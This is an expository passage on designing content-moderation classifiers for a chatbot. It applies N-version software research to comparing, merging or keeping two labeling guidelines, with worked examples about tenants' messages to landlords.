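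Rounding only moves the problem. If both programs round to whole meters, small differences near 100 no longer matter, but near 99.5 one program may round down and the other up. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no rule that each program applies separately can prevent this, except one that turns every number into the same value. If close numbers must give the same result, then 1 must match 2, 2 must match 3, and so on, until all numbers give the same result.

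The textbook chapter traces the problem to the specification, which would have to fix every calculation to the last digit to allow only one output. Knight and Leveson knew of a version of this problem before their 1986 experiment. When the Research Triangle Institute used the same programming task, small differences in precision had made correct programs look faulty, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers one function for comparing numbers with limited precision. The function removed many false disagreements, but it also contributed to the shared fault in the four programs that compared cosines instead of angles.

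Labeling guidelines also contain thresholds, although few are numbers. Under Guideline B, labelers judge whether a message would frighten most people. One labeler guesses that 55% of tenants would be frightened by a landlord's curt note, and another guesses 45%. Their estimates are close, and nobody can show that either is wrong, but they give the note opposite labels. Changing "most people" to "a quarter of people" would make them agree on this note, but the same disagreement would arise over milder ones.

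Brilliant and colleagues proposed that each program should signal when a comparison was too close to trust, so that the voter can ignore its result. Labelers could similarly mark close calls. It would then be better to look for mistakes and differences between rules in the disagreements where both labelers were sure. The drawback in software is that the system has less protection against faults while the voter is ignoring some of its programs. Likewise, if both labelers mark an item as close, neither label is much of a check on the other.

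Most of these disagreements end quickly. Once the aircraft climbs, the programs compute the same mode again. But if one program marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, while the others keep using it, their outputs may never match again. Labeling teams can also get stuck in disagreement. If Team A's lead adds the curt note to a list of acceptable examples, the team will pass every similar note, and the two guidelines will differ by a rule that neither author chose.

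### Whether the guidelines were meant to agree

Bishop's warning that diverse specifications may not be equivalent matters most when someone has to count errors. Littlewood and colleagues observe that deciding whether a program has failed typically requires a specification complete enough to judge its output in every possible case. If two specifications aren't equivalent, the same output can be correct under one and a failure under the other, as with the message about the dog.

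Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, distinguish three ways to make specifications diverse, and a disagreement has a different meaning under each:

- The specifications can express substantially the same requirements in different ways. Two wordings of one guideline should produce the same labels, so a disagreement suggests a slip, a close call or an unclear phrase.
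- They can demand different properties that imply the same behavior. One guideline might list everything to block, and the other everything to let through. If both lists were complete, they would give every item the same label, so a disagreement may expose a gap in one of them.
- They can demand different behavior. Guidelines based on the sender's intention and the recipient's fear belong here, and the teams should disagree about the dog.

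A developer that asked for different behavior shouldn't treat every disagreement as a defect, but it still has to decide what happens to the tenant's message. It can choose one rule, correct the text, and give it to both teams, or it can keep both rules and enforce them with two classifiers.

### Correcting the text and keeping one guideline

*Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process* (Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues, 1981) describes a project with two independent specifications for pilot software, which had features typical of programs that protect nuclear power plants. The researchers validated the specifications against the functional requirements, checked their consistency and integrity, and compared them with each other before programming.

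The comparison used symbolic execution, which works through a text with symbols in place of particular numbers. For a temperature rule, the result might be "shut down if T is above 600" from one specification and "shut down if T is 600 or more" from the other. Comparing these two results covers every temperature, including exactly 600, which a tester could easily forget to try.

When guidelines are written in ordinary English, the developer has to compare them on particular items, and will miss differences that those items don't reveal. If a difference affects one item in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of containing no affected items. Asking each guideline's author for difficult cases under every clause would find more differences than a larger random sample.

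Agreement between the specifications doesn't prove that they are right. Ramamoorthy and colleagues went on to produce two programs, and Knight and Leveson criticized their project, among others, for treating agreement as proof of correctness. Checking the specifications against the functional requirements offers some protection from shared errors, but none of the steps would reveal a gap in the requirements themselves.

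Chakrabarti and colleagues used a comparison to repair a single policy when they built training data for CoPE. They call the method binocular labeling, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers write a policy by hand.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the policy, changing the language as much as it can but keeping the style, format, length and meaning. The researchers tidy up the result.
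3. SafetyKit, a labeling tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a collection of texts under the reworded policy and then labels them again under the original.
4. The researchers set aside every text whose two labels match. They read the others and keep whichever label is more faithful to the original policy.
5. They revise the original policy in light of these cases and the tool's explanations of its labels. Then they return to step 2 with the new text.

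The researchers stopped when the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. F1 measures the overlap between two sets of flagged items. It is twice the number of items in both sets, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. If each wording flags 100 of 1,000 texts and 91 of the flagged texts are the same, F1 is 2 × 91 / 200 = 0.91, but the two wordings still label 18 texts differently. At the end, human labelers reviewed the remaining discrepancies and settled the final labels.

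The method is good at finding unclear phrases. If the rewritten version exempts "notice of legal steps" instead of "lawful warnings", the label for the message about the council might change, and a reviewer who reads the case can add a sentence about official complaints used as pressure. Using one tool for both passes removes differences between readers as a cause of mismatches, but the tool will still cause some itself. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent answers after minor changes in phrasing, so a person has to read each case to tell whether the policy was unclear.

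The method misses mistakes that both wordings share, as the clause about locked doors showed. Even if reviewers happened to see a text such as the landlord's heating schedule, they would judge its label by the original policy, which allows the text. An F1 score of 0.91 also measures how only one tool, SafetyKit, applies the policy. Labelers with less patience, or a different idea of a lawful warning, could still disagree about a policy that SafetyKit applies consistently.

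Comparing separately written guidelines can catch some of these omissions. Suppose two authors each have an even chance of thinking of a particular kind of harm, independently of each other. One author's guideline, or any faithful rewrite of it, covers half of such harms, while the two guidelines together cover 75%. If reviewers find every difference and adopt the right clauses, the repaired guideline also covers 75%, missing only the 25% that neither author thought of. Reviewers can't just combine the guidelines, though, because they would also keep both authors' bad bans, such as one on advice about locked bathroom doors. They have to judge each difference by the purpose of the guidelines.

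### Keeping both guidelines

The alternative is to leave the guidelines different, train one classifier on each team's labels and combine their outputs. Suppose each classifier flags 6% of exchanges, and 4% of all exchanges are flagged by both. Blocking every exchange that either classifier flags would stop 6 + 6 − 4 = 8% of exchanges, while blocking only those that both flag would stop 4%.

Which rule is better depends on what is in the 4% of exchanges that only one classifier flags. Suppose 500 of 10,000 exchanges are harmful. Both classifiers flag 400 exchanges, of which 360 are harmful. Only one classifier flags another 400, of which 100 are harmful, divided equally between the two classifiers. Neither classifier flags the other 40 harmful exchanges.

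| Blocking rule | Exchanges blocked | Harmful ones blocked | Harmless ones blocked | Harmful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 600 | 410 | 190 | 90 |
| Either classifier flags | 800 | 460 | 340 | 40 |
| Both classifiers flag | 400 | 360 | 40 | 140 |

Adding the second classifier and blocking on either flag stops 50 more harmful exchanges and 150 more harmless ones. A developer can estimate this ratio without searching all the traffic for missed harms, by having experts judge a sample of the exchanges that only one classifier flags. Here the experts would find that a quarter are harmful. Blocking three harmless exchanges for each harmful one could be acceptable to stop plans to injure someone, but probably not to stop rude letters, so the developer might block on either flag for violence and require both flags for insults.

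Engineers often choose the equivalent of blocking on either flag for shutdown systems. Bishop considers a pair of programs that takes the safe action whenever the two disagree, and compares it with three programs that take a majority vote. If each program has a 75% chance of containing no faults, the pair has a 94% chance of being safe, and the three programs have an 84% chance of hiding their faults completely. (For this comparison, he pessimistically assumes that the faulty programs in a group of three all have similar faults.)

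The comparison depends on having a safe action. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money but is unlikely to hurt anybody, while refusing to tell a mother how to open the bathroom door could hurt someone. Knight and Leveson pointed out in their reply to their critics that if producing no result didn't count as a failure, anyone could make a program as reliable as they liked by having it abort every time. Similarly, a filter could avoid missing any threats by blocking everything.

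Keeping both guidelines also protects the developer from its own bad decisions. Suppose one author included household devices and the other didn't, and each classifier catches 90% of the exchanges its guideline covers. If the developer keeps both texts, one classifier catches 90% of the heating schedules. If the developer compares the texts and puts the household-device clause in both, the two classifiers together catch between 90% and 99%, depending on how much their misses overlap. But if the reviewer decides that turning off the heating is not the developer's concern and deletes the clause, neither classifier covers the schedules.

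When misses are independent, repair catches more on average than one classifier only if the reviewer decides correctly more than about 91% of the time (0.90 / 0.99). If the misses overlap completely, repair never catches more. These figures leave out harmless exchanges, where repair does better when it removes a bad ban that one classifier would have kept enforcing.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar trade-off in software. In theory, two programs written by much worse methods can form a more reliable system than two written by better ones, if the worse methods produce programs that differ enough. They doubt that anyone could recognize such a case in practice. They suggest, among other criteria, diversifying first where the risk of common failures looks greatest despite other precautions. For the labeling teams, that might mean two definitions of a threat, because experts disagree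 about what counts as one, and a single rule for medicine doses, because a pharmacist can check it.

### How two guidelines become one again

A developer can pay for two guidelines and then lose the difference between them while preparing the data. The easiest way to do this is to pool both teams' labels and train one classifier. Suppose the pooled data contain 200 messages like the one about the dog, and each team has labeled all of them. With 200 "acceptable" labels and 200 "harmful" ones, the classifier learns to score such messages near 0.5. It will block nearly all of them if the developer blocks scores above 0.4, and almost none if the cutoff is 0.6, so whoever sets the threshold decides how these messages are treated. If Team A labeled four times as much data as Team B, the score will lean toward Guideline A. Training two classifiers on the pool wouldn't restore the difference, because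 both would learn the same mixture.

Sending disputes to one adjudicator has a similar effect, although it looks like careful quality control. The teams' labels already match where they agree, and the adjudicator picks one label for both datasets where they don't. The two datasets are then identical, so classifiers trained on them again share one specification, which partly reflects the adjudicator's opinions.

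In the worked example, teams with separate guidelines each mislabeled 515 items, including 220 that both got wrong. An adjudicator who settled all 590 disputes correctly would cut each team's errors to 220 without adding any shared errors. An adjudicator who got one dispute in ten wrong would add 59 shared errors.

| Arrangement | Errors per team | Wrong in both teams |
|---|---|---|
| One shared guideline, no adjudicator | 515 | 268 |
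| Separate guidelines, no adjudicator | 515 | 220 |
| Separate guidelines, adjudicator always right | 220 | 220 |
| Separate guidelines, adjudicator wrong on 10% of disputes | 279 | 279 |

If the adjudicator is wrong on more than about 8% of disputes, the teams share more errors than they did with one guideline and no adjudicator, although each dataset is still much more accurate. Using an adjudicator therefore makes sense for a developer that wants one good dataset, but a second filter adds almost nothing.

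To correct slips without merging the rules, the developer can have one reviewer check Team A's labels against Guideline A and a different reviewer check Team B's against Guideline B. Neither reviewer decides which team's label is right. The four-page complaint would get a corrected label in Team A's data, while the message about the dog would keep both of its labels. If the deposit message is unclear under both guidelines, each author can clarify the exemption separately. A policy mistake that both authors copied into their guidelines would remain, since the reviewers would enforce it.

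### What two rules cost

The most visible drawback of blocking on either flag is that it stops more harmless exchanges. In the table of blocking rules, it stopped 340, compared with 190 for one classifier. At the same rates, a service that handles a million exchanges a day would block 15,000 more harmless ones daily. Some of those users would rephrase their message and try again, but others would give up on a letter they needed.

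Maintaining two guidelines takes roughly twice the work, because each needs its own author, examples, quiz, coordinator and test set. A change in housing law has to go into both texts, and if an editor updates only one, the guidelines will differ in a way nobody intended. A written list of the intended differences would help editors recognize the unintended ones. Whoever keeps the list must have read both guidelines, so that person shouldn't also answer the labelers' questions.

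Users also find it harder to predict what the chatbot will do. When either classifier can block, the chatbot allows only exchanges that both guidelines allow. If the developer published that combined rule, a tenant could learn that the chatbot won't write a message that states an intention to injure or one that would frighten most people. But few users will read two definitions of a threat. If the developer publishes only one, some tenants will follow it exactly and still have their letters blocked.

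Appeals make the problem worse. The tenant who wrote about the dog appeals, saying he only wanted to catch his landlord at home. A reviewer using Guideline A would restore the message, and one using Guideline B would not. The company can give him only one answer, so someone has to decide which guideline counts. If successful appeals then go into both teams' training data as corrected labels, the appeals team becomes the single adjudicator.
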